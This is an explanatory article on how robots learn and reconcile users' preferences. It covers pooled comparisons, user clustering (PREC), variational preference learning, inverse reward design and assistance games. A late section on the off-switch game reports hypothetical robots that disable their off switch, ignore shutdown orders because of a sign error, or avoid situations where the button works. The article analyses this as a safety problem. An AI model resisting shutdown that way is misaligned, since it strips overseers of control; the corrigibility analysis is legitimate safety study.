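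The compromise is optimal only because large errors count disproportionately. If discomfort grew in direct proportion to the error, every distance between 0.5 and 1.5 metres would give the same average discomfort of 0.5. If it rose steeply and then levelled off, the robot would do better to satisfy one half of the people completely.

### What pooled comparisons measure

A robot that learns from pooled comparisons may not settle on 1.0 metres even if discomfort is squared. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what such a robot learns when its data leave out something that affects people's answers, which they call hidden context. If the robot stores the answers but not who gave them, each person's identity is hidden context.

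They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of random pairs, a reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model ranks the options by their Borda count. This is the share of comparisons that an option wins against the others, averaged over everyone who answers. (It is also a well-known voting rule.)

Suppose the robot can stand anywhere from 0 to 2 metres away, and people always choose the distance closer to their ideal. Half the users want 0.5 metres and half want 1.5 metres. The first group prefers 0.5 metres to every other distance, while the second prefers it only to shorter distances, which make up a quarter of the range. Averaging the two groups gives 0.5 metres a Borda count of 62.5%, and 1.5 metres has the same count by symmetry. A distance of 1.0 metres beats half the range for both groups, so its count is 50%. A flexible reward would therefore send the robot to one of the two ideals. Fitting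 a parabola with a single peak to the same answers would instead put the peak at 1.0 metres.

Pooling also hides how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 users gain 1 point each from faster movement and 40 lose 5 points each. The total is 60 − 200 = −140, so the robot should move slowly. But 60% of the answers favour the fast movement, so the Bradley–Terry model scores it ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the slow one.

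More comparisons would not help, because the 40 users would give the same answers if they lost only 1 point each. The total would then be +20, and the fast movement would be the right choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from comparisons alone. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from poor families pay for college. A chatbot trained on the pooled feedback therefore learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

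Careless answers can lead to a better decision, because people who lose 5 points from the fast movement rarely choose it by mistake, while people who gain 1 point often fail to choose it. In the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, those who gain pick the fast movement 73% of the time and those who lose pick it less than 1% of the time. The fast movement then gets only 44% of all answers, so the robot correctly slows down. If everyone answers more carefully, with β = 2, its share rises to 53% and the robot speeds up again.

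Pooling preserves the ranking if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every option. The speed example violates this condition because people disagree much more about the fast movement than about the slow one.

Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport what they want. Suppose 60 hurried users rank the fast, close trajectory A first, the intermediate trajectory C second and the slow, distant trajectory B last, while 40 cautious users rank them in the opposite order. A wins 60% of its comparisons, C 50% and B 40%, so the robot chooses A. If the cautious users pretend to like C best, C wins 70% and the robot chooses it instead. The hurried users can restore A by pretending to like C least. Nurses who share a robot might coordinate like this, though strangers who each own one are unlikely to.

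Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that people disagree. They tried this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. In one version of the method, the visible features explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness, but only 53% when the team combined the two sets. A robot maker could run the same check before pooling its users' answers, although it wouldn't identify which users object to fast handovers.

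### Sorting users into groups

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, propose a group design called PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering). Each user watches a different set of short clips and labels each one good or bad. The system then works as follows:

1. It puts everyone's clips together, ignores the labels, and trains a neural network called an encoder to predict how each action will change the robot's state. The encoder turns every state and action into 128 numbers and stays fixed from then on.
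2. The designer chooses the number of groups, K. The system creates a small reward network for each group, which takes the encoder's 128 numbers as input.
3. For each user, the system calculates how probable the user's labels are under each reward, and assigns the user to the group whose reward explains them best.
4. It retrains each reward on the labels of the group's members. Everyone else's labels also count, at 5% of the weight.
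5. It repeats the assignment and the retraining for eight rounds.
6. Reinforcement learning produces one policy for each reward from movements recorded earlier.

Suppose a system has one reward for each of two groups of users. Under the first group's reward, a user calls trajectory A good with probability 0.8 and trajectory B good with probability 0.3. Under the reward for the second group, who are cautious, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8. A new user labels A bad and B good. Her labels have a probability of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 under the first reward and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 under the second. If she was equally likely to belong to either group beforehand, the probability that she belongs to the cautious group is now 0.56 / (0.06 + 0.56), or about 90%.

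The encoder can learn from all users because the way a robot moves doesn't depend on who is watching, and wrong labels can't damage it because it isn't trained on labels. The 5% weight stops a group with very few members from fitting their labels too closely. Kim, Lee and colleagues prove that alternating between assignment and retraining never makes the method's objective worse, but this doesn't guarantee that the method finds the best groups.

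### How well the groups worked

The team tested PREC only in simulation, on four robots that run, walk or hop. Thirty scripted users, rather than people, labelled the clips. Each user was a set of weights on three qualities of movement, such as a stable posture, a regular gait and low energy use.

The team judged the grouping by computing a silhouette score from users' true weights. The score is close to 1 if users resemble their own group much more than the nearest other group, and negative if they would fit better in another group. The table gives averages over the four robots, with 50 labels per user.

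| | 2 groups | 3 groups | 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Best alternative | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |

PREC's advantage is negligible with two groups and large with five. The comparison also favoured the best alternatives, because they worked directly with the three qualities that determined the labels, while PREC had to learn what mattered.

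Grouping users well is only useful if each group's policy suits its members. Kim, Lee and colleagues scored each user's satisfaction from 0 to 1 and summarised the scores in three ways. Utilitarian welfare is the average over all users. Egalitarian welfare is the average over the least satisfied 30%. Nash welfare is the geometric mean, which falls sharply if anyone's satisfaction is close to 0. If one design gives seven users 0.9 and three users 0.2, while another gives all ten 0.65, the first has higher utilitarian welfare (0.69 against 0.65) but lower egalitarian welfare (0.2 against 0.65) and lower Nash welfare (about 0.57 against 0.65).

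| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.9, three at 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Everyone at 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A company that looked only at the average would choose the first design and leave three customers unhappy.

The team reports that, with error-free labels, PREC with three or five groups beat the pooled and individual designs on all three measures for all four robots, though in the caption to the same results it claims only near-best performance in most cases. The pattern largely held when simulated errors altered 16% or 28% of the labels. But the least satisfied users could still do badly. On Ant, a four-legged robot, their satisfaction averaged 0.17, compared with 0.47 for all users. The benefit of the 5% weight is less clear than the team suggests. With an ordinary encoder, adding it lowered all three welfare measures on two of the four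 robots.

The best design depends on how much each user is willing to label. On the hopping robot, PREC did much better than the pooled and individual designs when users gave 10 to 50 labels each. With 500 labels each, individual rewards had the highest utilitarian and Nash welfare. If each clip showed a 3.2-second handover, watching 50 would take less than three minutes and watching 500 would take about 27 minutes. Half an hour is a lot to ask of a café customer, but probably reasonable for someone who will wear an exoskeleton every day.

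### The cost of testing every policy

Kim, Lee and colleagues also argue for a small number of policies because somebody has to check each one before people use it. They report that the US Food and Drug Administration classifies powered leg exoskeletons for medical use as Class II prescription devices, with special controls that include software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. If testing one policy takes 40 hours, testing three takes 120 hours, and testing a separate policy for each of 30 users takes 1,200.

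This argument assumes that the company has to test every policy separately. That is plausible for neural networks trained on different rewards, since good behaviour in one is little evidence of good behaviour in another. It is less convincing for a device with a few adjustable settings. The ankle braces in Ingraham and colleagues' study had two, strength and timing, so a company could test the permitted range of both once and let each wearer choose within it.

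A policy that keeps learning after the sale is harder to check, because each update may invalidate earlier tests. In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) propose judging a robot over its whole working life, with a penalty for changing its policy or body faster than anyone can verify the changes. A group design has the advantage that if a user's tastes change, the company can move them to another policy it has already tested.

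### One policy that takes the preference as an input

A company can also train a single policy that takes the user's preference as an input, so it doesn't have to retrain the policy for each new user. Robledo and colleagues did this with style.

Choi, Dance and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Navigation Skills to Human Preference*, built such a policy for a wheeled robot at NAVER LABS. Its input includes seven behaviour parameters. Four limit the robot's speed and acceleration, for driving and for turning. The other three are the penalty for a collision or emergency stop, the number of seconds before a possible collision at which the robot counts as too close to another moving agent, and the penalty for getting that close. During training, ten simulated robots shared each maze, and each robot received random parameter values at the start of an episode,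 so the policy had to learn to drive under any setting in the permitted range.

The team compared the adaptable policy with nine policies trained on fixed settings, each in three layouts. The adaptable policy earned more reward in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and its average reward was slightly higher (181 against 175), so flexibility did little harm to its performance overall.

Dance and Choi (2020) point out that one policy can also switch settings mid-job, for example after delivering full cups and before carrying dirty ones back, without losing track of its surroundings. The speed limit is also firm because the policy can only choose speeds below it, whereas a penalty would only discourage driving fast.

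But the team never used the policy to serve different people. Five colleagues each answered 20 comparisons about a robot that delivers drinks in a café, and the team pooled all 100 answers to find one setting. The participants had discussed beforehand how the robot should behave, and agreed on a walking pace, few changes of direction and enough distance from people. They then preferred the chosen setting to random ones in 27 of 30 simulated comparisons and 28 of 30 with videos from a real café. This shows that the search works when people broadly agree. Dance and Choi acknowledge that allowing for differences between participants could improve their preference model.

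In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) give the robot reward weights as input. Their simulated robot searches a house for an object. The designer defines a reward for each of several objectives, and in every training episode the robot receives random weights that add up to 1. With weights on time, exploration and safety, (1, 0, 0) suits someone in a hurry, while (0, 0.3, 0.7) suits a parent whose child has just fallen asleep.

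After training, the policy stays fixed and the robot only has to estimate how much weight the user gives each of the designer's objectives, which takes at most five numbers. It can find the weights under which the policy would most likely have produced the user's demonstration, fit weights to the user's comparisons of trajectories, or have a language model translate an instruction into weights. Comparisons worked best, and in the team's human evaluation, comparing two groups of trajectories, each generated with its own set of weights, was 17.8% more effective than comparing single trajectories, probably because a group makes the difference in style easier to see. The method assumes that the user's preferences don't change and that a weighted sum of the objectives can represent them.

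A single adaptable policy is harder to test than a fixed one. Seven parameters with ten values each give 10 million settings, and a neural network that behaves well at two neighbouring settings may still do something odd between them.

### A learned code for each user

Reward weights work only if the designer knows which objectives people care about. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduce variational preference learning (VPL), which instead learns how users differ. VPL represents each user by a code, a short list of numbers with no preset meaning.

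A network reads a few of one person's comparisons and estimates a probability distribution over codes. A second network takes a code and a state and returns a reward. The two are trained together on many users' answers, so that the code estimated from some of a person's answers helps predict that person's other answers. A penalty keeps the estimated codes close to a standard distribution, so the system doesn't give every user an unrelated code. The policy is then trained with codes drawn from that distribution. When a new user answers a few questions, the system estimates their code and passes it to the policy.

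The scale of the learned rewards initially varied widely between codes, which made it harder to train one policy for all of them. To fix this, Poddar and colleagues replaced each state's reward with the average probability that a given user would prefer it to other states. This is again the Borda count, but calculated for one person, so it no longer mixes the preferences of people who want opposite things.

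In a simulated maze where users wanted the robot to go to different places, the policy trained on a reward pooled across users went to the wrong place. VPL inferred the right destination and performed close to a policy that was given the destination from the start. Choosing questions by information gain halved the number of questions VPL needed.

The team also tested VPL on language data, with simulated users who judged answers by different criteria. With two kinds of user, VPL predicted 75% of preferences correctly, compared with 50% for a pooled reward. With four, the figures were 61% and 53%. The pooled reward could hardly have done well, because the team had removed answers on which all users agreed. VPL still did better when a quarter of a user's answers were wrong, but not when half were wrong, since the answers then contained no information.

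Kim, Lee and colleagues found that PREC did better than VPL when there were few labels. However, they had to adapt VPL to use good-or-bad labels instead of comparisons, and they changed how it estimates codes, so the result is only weak evidence against the original VPL.

### New users and unusual users

The designs differ most when a user has given few answers or wants something that nobody else wants.

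| Design | New user with few answers | User unlike all the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Gets the standard behaviour at once | Keeps getting the standard behaviour |
| Individual reward | Gets unreliable behaviour at first | Gets suitable behaviour after enough answers |
| PREC | Could join a group after a few labels | Gets the nearest group's policy, however many labels they give |
| Policy with reward weights as input | Needs to reveal only a few numbers | Gets any mix of the designer's objectives, but nothing outside them |
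| VPL | Starts with a typical code, which each answer refines | Gets a suitable code only if training covered similar preferences |

Group designs are quick because they only have to identify which group a user belongs to. With three groups, that takes at most 1.6 bits of information, which a few clear answers can provide. PREC could assign a new user to a group by repeating its assignment step, although the team only tested users whose labels were already in the training data.

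The same simplicity is a disadvantage for an unusual user. Suppose one group's policy keeps the robot 0.5 metres away, the other's keeps it 1.5 metres away, and someone wants 3 metres. PREC will put that person in the second group, and another thousand labels won't bring the robot's distance any closer to 3 metres. A policy that takes distance as an input, trained on values up to 2 metres, can at least keep the robot 2 metres away.

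A robot can sometimes detect that no group's reward fits a user. In the earlier PREC example, suppose a user labels both A and B bad. Those labels have a probability of 0.14 under either reward, but 0.25 if each label is decided by a coin toss. Two labels are too few to show that neither group fits her, but if every group's reward explained dozens of her labels worse than coin tosses did, the company should offer her an individual reward.

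### Two people in one room

None of these designs determines what the robot should do when two people who want opposite things are both present. Suppose the hurried user and the cautious user sit side by side on a sofa and the arm moves past both. The robot knows both rewards perfectly and can follow A, B or C.

| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried user | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Cautious user | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
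| Total | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Lower of the two scores | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.96 |

All three trajectories have the same total score, so a utilitarian robot has no reason to prefer any of them. A robot that maximises the lower score or the product of the scores chooses the compromise, C.

These answers depend on how the robot measures each person's reward. Doubling the hurried user's weights to (4, 0) doesn't change that user's own choices of trajectory, but the totals become 4.0 for A, 3.4 for C and 2.8 for B, so a robot that maximises the total chooses A. The lower scores become 0.4 for A, 1.0 for C and 1.2 for B, so a robot that protects the worse-off person now chooses B. Only the product rule still selects C, because doubling one person's scores doubles every product. But adding 2 points to each of the hurried user's scores, which also leaves that user's ranking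 unchanged, gives B the highest product. A designer who uses the product therefore has to decide what counts as zero, for example receiving no cup at all.

The robot can also take turns. Alternating between A and B gives the hurried user an average of 1.2 and the cautious user 1.0, the same as choosing C every time. In the example with squared discomfort, alternating between 0.5 and 1.5 metres gives each person an average discomfort of 0.5, twice as much as standing at 1.0 metres. Taking turns is better if people care mostly about whether the robot is within their tolerance range, because each person is then satisfied half the time instead of never.

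Asking people what they want can also invite exaggeration. If the robot averages two people's requested distances and one person asks for 0.5 metres, the other can get the 1.5 metres they want by asking for 2.5. The person who wants the robot close has less room to exaggerate, because nobody can ask for a distance below zero.

Before choosing a rule, the robot should look for a movement that reduces the conflict. Suppose it can carry the cup round behind the sofa on a trajectory D with features (0.8, 0.7). The hurried user scores D at 1.6 and the cautious user scores it at 1.4. D has the highest total, the highest minimum score and the highest product of the two scores, and this remains true when the hurried user's weights double.

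## Acting while unsure what the person wants

The robot in front of the sofa had the exact reward for each person. Usually a robot has only a probability for each candidate reward, such as the 77% it gave to "cautious" after a single answer, and it has to choose an action despite the 23% chance that "cautious" is wrong.

A robot that is unsure what its user wants can act on its best guess, or it can choose the trajectory with the highest average score, weighted by the probability of each possible preference. The two methods often agree, but not when a mistake would be serious. Suppose the fast, close trajectory A would badly frighten the cautious user, so that she scores it at −10 instead of 0.4, and the robot is 80% sure that its user is hurried. If it acts on its best guess, it chooses A. Averaged over both users, A scores 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × (−10) = −0.56, while the slow, distant trajectory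 B scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.80, so the robot chooses B.

Choosing the highest average score across the candidate rewards makes only limited use of the robot's uncertainty. If the robot can't learn anything more, this is the same as optimising one fixed reward, the average of the candidates. Uncertainty matters more when the robot can ask a question or plans for the case in which it is wrong.

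### What an answer is worth

Under the original scores, A and B both average 1.1 if the user is equally likely to be hurried or cautious. If she truthfully tells the robot which she is, it can score 1.8 with a hurried user or 1.6 with a cautious one, an average of 1.7. Her answer therefore raises the average reward by 0.6. The gain is smaller when the robot is already surer which kind of user she is.

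| Belief that the user is cautious | Average score without asking | Average score after a truthful answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.77 | 1.37 | 1.65 | 0.28 |
| 0.92 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 0.10 |

The robot should ask only if the question would annoy the user less than the value in the last column. If an interruption is as bad for the user as losing 0.3 points, the robot should ask at even odds but not at 77%. An answer that applies to the next 20 handovers is worth 20 times as much, so a robot that will stay with one person should ask early.

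Real answers are noisy. If the user chooses between A and B as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, one answer at even odds is worth 0.32 instead of 0.60. When the belief is at 77%, one more answer is worth nothing, because the robot could choose B whatever the user says. If the user chose B, the belief would rise to 92%, and if the user chose A, it would return to even odds, where A and B are tied. The same question still has an information gain of 0.16 bits, because information gain does not measure whether an answer could change what the robot does.

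The value of a truthful answer depends on the stakes as much as on the robot's uncertainty. In the example with the frightened user, the robot is already 80% sure, but an answer is still worth 0.96, more than at even odds in the table.

When a robot asks a question, the person has to make an effort to judge what it proposes. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) accounts for this effort by having the assistant consider how easily the user can evaluate each proposal when choosing among them. Aliasghari and Nejat keep the effort low in PARAssist by turning each candidate task into a question, such as "Do you want me to bring you a cup?" The robot can then explain why it suggested the task.

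### A written reward as evidence

A robot can also be unsure about a reward that somebody wrote down for it. Inverse reward design, the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well there:

P(proxy | w, training setting) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the training setting)

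Here w stands for the true weights and β for how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate w:

P(w | proxy) ∝ exp(β × w · φ) / Z(w) × P(w)

φ is the average of the features that the robot produces when it follows the proxy in the training setting. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written, so that a candidate gains nothing by giving everything a high score.

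The designer tested the cup robot only on A and B, and wrote the weights (1, 1.1). Suppose half the rewards she could have written lead to A and half to B. If her true weights are (1, 1.1), B is only 0.06 points better than A, and with β = 1 the chance that she would write a reward leading to B is 51%. If they are (1, 5), B is 2.4 points better and the chance is 92%. A robot that initially considers the two sets of weights equally likely will give (1, 5) a probability of 64% after seeing her reward, although she wrote (1, 1.1). Her reward showed that she wanted B in that kitchen, which she would want with either set of weights.

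Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate inverse reward design with Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, and there is none on her training map. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on that map, so her reward is no evidence about lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through lava, whereas one that uses inverse reward design remains unsure whether lava is harmless or disastrous.

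To make use of this, the robot has to plan cautiously. The rule is to choose the trajectory whose score is highest under its worst candidate:

chosen trajectory = the one that maximises (minimum over w of w · Φ)

The rule can go wrong when applied directly. In the narrow kitchen, the choice was between a fast movement (0.9, 0.3) and a slow one (0.3, 0.7).

| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Score under (1, 1.1) | 1.23 | 1.07 |
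| Score under (1, 5) | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Worst case | 1.23 | 1.07 |
| Score minus that of B, under (1, 1.1) | 0.05 | −0.11 |
| Score minus that of B, under (1, 5) | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Worst case compared with B | −1.9 | −0.5 |

The direct rule picks the fast movement because (1, 1.1) gives lower scores to everything, so it is always the worst case. If the robot first subtracts the score of B, the behaviour the designer approved, it picks the slow movement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the behaviour from the training map worked best. Their robot also applied the rule separately at each step, which is more cautious and worked better when the robot had only a sample of the candidates. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes another rule that avoids states whose reward varies widely between candidates.

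The team tested the method on simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The cautious robot entered lava much less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava feature and received only 50 raw sensor values for each square. It did worse when the designer had written the reward for the output of a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

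The results are encouraging, but they come from small grids and simulated designers. The method also needs candidates that can express the true reward, at least approximately. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't foresee also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. A cup robot would refuse a new and better path round the sofa for the same reason. The team expects that asking the designer further questions will be key to solving this problem.

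### Learning and helping in the same game

An assistance game combines asking, watching and acting. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a person and a robot in which both can act, see the state and each other's actions, and receive the person's reward. Only the person knows the reward weights, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible set of weights. If the robot learns that the person wants coffee, it tries to get coffee for her rather than wanting coffee itself.

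Most methods described so far learn a reward before acting on it. *AssistanceZero* (2025), following Shah and colleagues (2020) and others, presents assistance games as an alternative that accounts for the interaction and for what the assistant still doesn't know. If trajectories A and B begin with the same two seconds of movement, the cup robot can start immediately and watch whether the user reaches out. If a chair blocks one of them, the robot doesn't need to ask which the user prefers. A robot that learns the reward first might ask ten questions about a choice that never comes up.

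The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person makes two items of office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. In one case, each staple is worth 0.51 to her and each paperclip 0.49. If she ignored the robot's response, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A user might exaggerate a demonstration for the same reason, and a robot that expects people to demonstrate only what they would do anyway will misread it.

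Finding the best pair of strategies takes a lot of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the computation by an exponential factor and no longer had to assume that the person is perfectly rational. The original game keeps the person's reward fixed. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, allowed it to change from round to round and measured how far the person and robot fall short of the best joint strategy in hindsight.

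Tests of assistance games with people are rare. *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, notes that assistance games had been explored only in simple settings. The team trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft, and in a study with people it reduced the number of actions participants needed to finish a building. This is real progress on the computation but weak evidence about handovers, because the assistant had to work out what people were building, not how they like to be approached, and a misplaced block can't hurt anyone. Among physical robots, the closest recent test with people is the 2026 study by Merker, Walker and Bobu, whose robot asked about the features it was unsure of. The study tested this questioning but not the other parts of an assistance game.

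### The argument for accepting correction

If a robot is unsure what a person wants, it seems to have a reason to let her stop it. The argument has four premises:

1. The robot's goal is to maximise the person's reward.
2. The robot is unsure what that reward is.
3. What the person does, including pressing a stop button, is evidence about it.
4. The true reward is among the candidates the robot considers.

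*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a small decision problem. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. Suppose the plan is a handover worth 3 points if the user welcomes it and −5 if she doesn't, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot is 80% sure that the handover is welcome, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 5 = 1.4. If it waits, a user who never errs will stop only the unwelcome handovers, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4.

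Waiting is never worse with such a user, because she removes only the bad outcomes. It can be worse if she presses the wrong button 10% of the time.

| Belief that the handover is welcome | Act at once | Wait, user never errs | Wait, user errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.40 | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| 95% | 2.60 | 2.85 | 2.54 |
| 99% | 2.92 | 2.97 | 2.67 |

Above about 94%, the robot does better by its own estimate if it doesn't let her interfere. For a bell-shaped belief about the plan's value, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general result:

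advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × P(correction)

S measures how strongly the person's chance of letting the robot continue rises with the plan's true value, and P(correction) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her judgement, and the second is the robot's expected loss if her corrections were random.

### Objections to the first three premises

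The first premise holds for a planner that explicitly maximises the person's estimated reward. It may not hold for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which may learn a different goal, as the policy that carried the cup to the red chair did. Training the network on an assistance game doesn't guarantee that it will reason as the argument requires.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also proves a difficulty for corrigibility, which means, roughly, that an AI system accepts correction and shutdown and doesn't work around them. No single reward can make an agent meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain class, in which the agent can replace its future rewards with a higher constant. A defender can reply that the goal in an assistance game is the person's reward, which a robot can't raise by editing its own software.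 This reply is good if the robot really has that goal, so it depends heavily on the first premise.

The second premise becomes weaker as the robot learns. Once σ reaches 0, waiting has no benefit. Little is lost if the robot's certainty is justified, because it already does what the person wants, but that certainty may be unjustified. The robot whose user disliked motor noise was 92% sure that she was cautious, and more answers of the same kind would have made it even more sure.

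A designer could keep the robot less certain about what the person wants than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives the robot more reason to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that their model treats the person as the robot's only source of information. With other sources, a robot might disable its off switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

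The third premise fails when the person's decisions are poor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a robot in an assistance game will shut down when it should. They include that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed. The latter fails if someone stops the arm because she has heard a child behind it and the robot hasn't.

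People may also still be learning what they like, as the newcomers to exoskeletons were. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulated people who had to learn by trial and error which of several options gave the most reward. A robot that took this learning into account helped them, but one that assumed they already knew what they wanted could leave them worse off than having no robot.

The usual response is to give the robot a better model of how people make mistakes. Such a model is right for deciding which handover to offer, but a stop button should not depend on it, because the button would then work only for people whose judgement the model rates as reliable.

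### A wrong sign in the reward

The fourth premise is the most fragile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot whose programmers may have made a sign error. The person is equally likely to be either of two types, and the robot chooses between a risky action and a safe one.

| | Type 0 | Type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true score | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, score with the sign error | 2 | 54 |
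| Safe action, either way | 1 | 1 |

Being unsure which type of person it serves doesn't stop the faulty robot from taking the risky action, because it rates that action as better for both types, whatever the person orders. If 10% of robots have the error, 5% of cases end in a loss of 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no case can earn more than 2 points, the robot does more harm than good on average, whatever orders it receives.

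The faulty robot ignores her if she orders a shutdown halfway through the risky action, because it expects 54 points from carrying on. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, she can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that starts the risky one. She then earns 1 point from the 90% of robots that work and 0 from the rest, or 0.9 on average.

Even this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the button works. Carey tries two fixes. The first, a large reward for shutting down, makes the healthy robots shut down too. The second gives the robot exactly the reward it would have received by continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the robot's reward, but not if it slightly increases it, for example because the robot can use the button's parts for something else.

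One reply is that programmers should include their own possible mistakes among the candidates. In Carey's example, a robot that considered a sign error possible could learn from the person's objections. But he argues that nobody can list every mistake, and that reasoning over all possible rewards would take too much computation. Another proposal is for the robot to obey for a trial period, check whether its model predicts the person's orders, and defer to her permanently if it doesn't. Carey objects that this check can fail if the robot can't distinguish two actions. If the cup robot mistook "stop" for "slow down", its predictions would look perfect, but it would still slow down every time she told it to stop.

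*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) does not use a list of candidate goals. Its assistant tries to increase the person's control over her surroundings, whatever her goal may be. That would favour putting the cup where she can easily reach it, but it gives little guidance on how fast the arm should move.

The argument for accepting correction is valid and is a good reason to build robots that ask. But it does not justify leaving out a separate way to stop them, because the errors that make a stop button necessary often also make the argument's premises false. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious mistakes.

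### Speed and force limits outside the reward

The same reasoning applies to limits on speed and force. A designer could put safety into the reward as a penalty, or keep it outside as a constraint:

maximise R(trajectory), subject to speed ≤ v_max, contact force ≤ F_max and clearance ≥ c_min

Under the hurried user's weights (2, 0), the full-speed collision beats trajectory A by only 0.2 points, so a contact penalty above 0.2 makes A the better choice. But an algorithm might just as well learn the weights (20, 0) from her comparisons. The collision then leads by 2 points, and a penalty of 1 point no longer prevents it. A constraint rules out the collision under any weights, so an error in the learned reward can't make the robot choose it. The robot can then use the person's preferences to choose among the remaining movements or to tighten the limits for her, but never to loosen them.

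Designers have to choose limits with the expectation that optimisation will push the robot up to them. A robot that serves a hurried user will move at the maximum permitted speed all day, so that speed has to be safe for routine use. Constraints also cover only hazards that somebody has measured, so an arm can respect every limit on speed and force and still spill hot coffee into someone's lap.

Nguyen and colleagues apply the same separation to updates in robots that keep learning after they are sold. The robot may adopt a change only if it stays within a set of permitted states, however useful the change is expected to be. They find that existing systems don't explicitly stop an update from removing an ability that safety depends on, and that safeguards largely don't cover changes in the robot's body.

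The international standard for robots of this kind is ISO 13482. Its first edition, from 2014, covers personal care robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the second edition, which will replace the first, as a final draft awaiting approval. *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, a webinar page from the testing company Intertek, already refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026". The new edition may have appeared since, or Intertek may only expect it to.

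The new edition extends the scope to service robots in personal and commercial use, and bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. It excludes medical robots and industrial robots, the latter of which fall under ISO 10218 according to *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body DIN. The new edition would therefore cover a robot that hands over cups at home, but not one that trains a stroke patient's arm as medical treatment.

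## When the robot changes what the person wants

Most of the methods so far assume that a robot can learn and satisfy a person's preferences without changing them. But a robot that hands someone cups every day for months may well cause a preference shift, a change in what the person wants that results from the robot's own behaviour.

Suppose the cautious user chose the slow, distant trajectory B in January and accepts the fast, close trajectory A in June. A preference shift is only one of four possible explanations:

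- She liked A all along, and the robot misread her answers in January. Only the robot's estimate has changed.
- She has got used to the robot. She wants to feel safe, as she did in January, but after watching the arm stop in time on a hundred occasions she feels safe with A.
- She has adjusted her behaviour. She still prefers B, but the robot keeps offering A and she is tired of pushing it away.
- Her preference has shifted. Months of fast handovers have made her impatient, and she now cares more about speed than distance.

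Giving her a free choice between A and B in June would reveal the third case, because she would pick B. It wouldn't distinguish the second case from the fourth, but comparing her with similar users whose robots had always followed B could help. If those users also accept A by June, familiarity is the more likely explanation.

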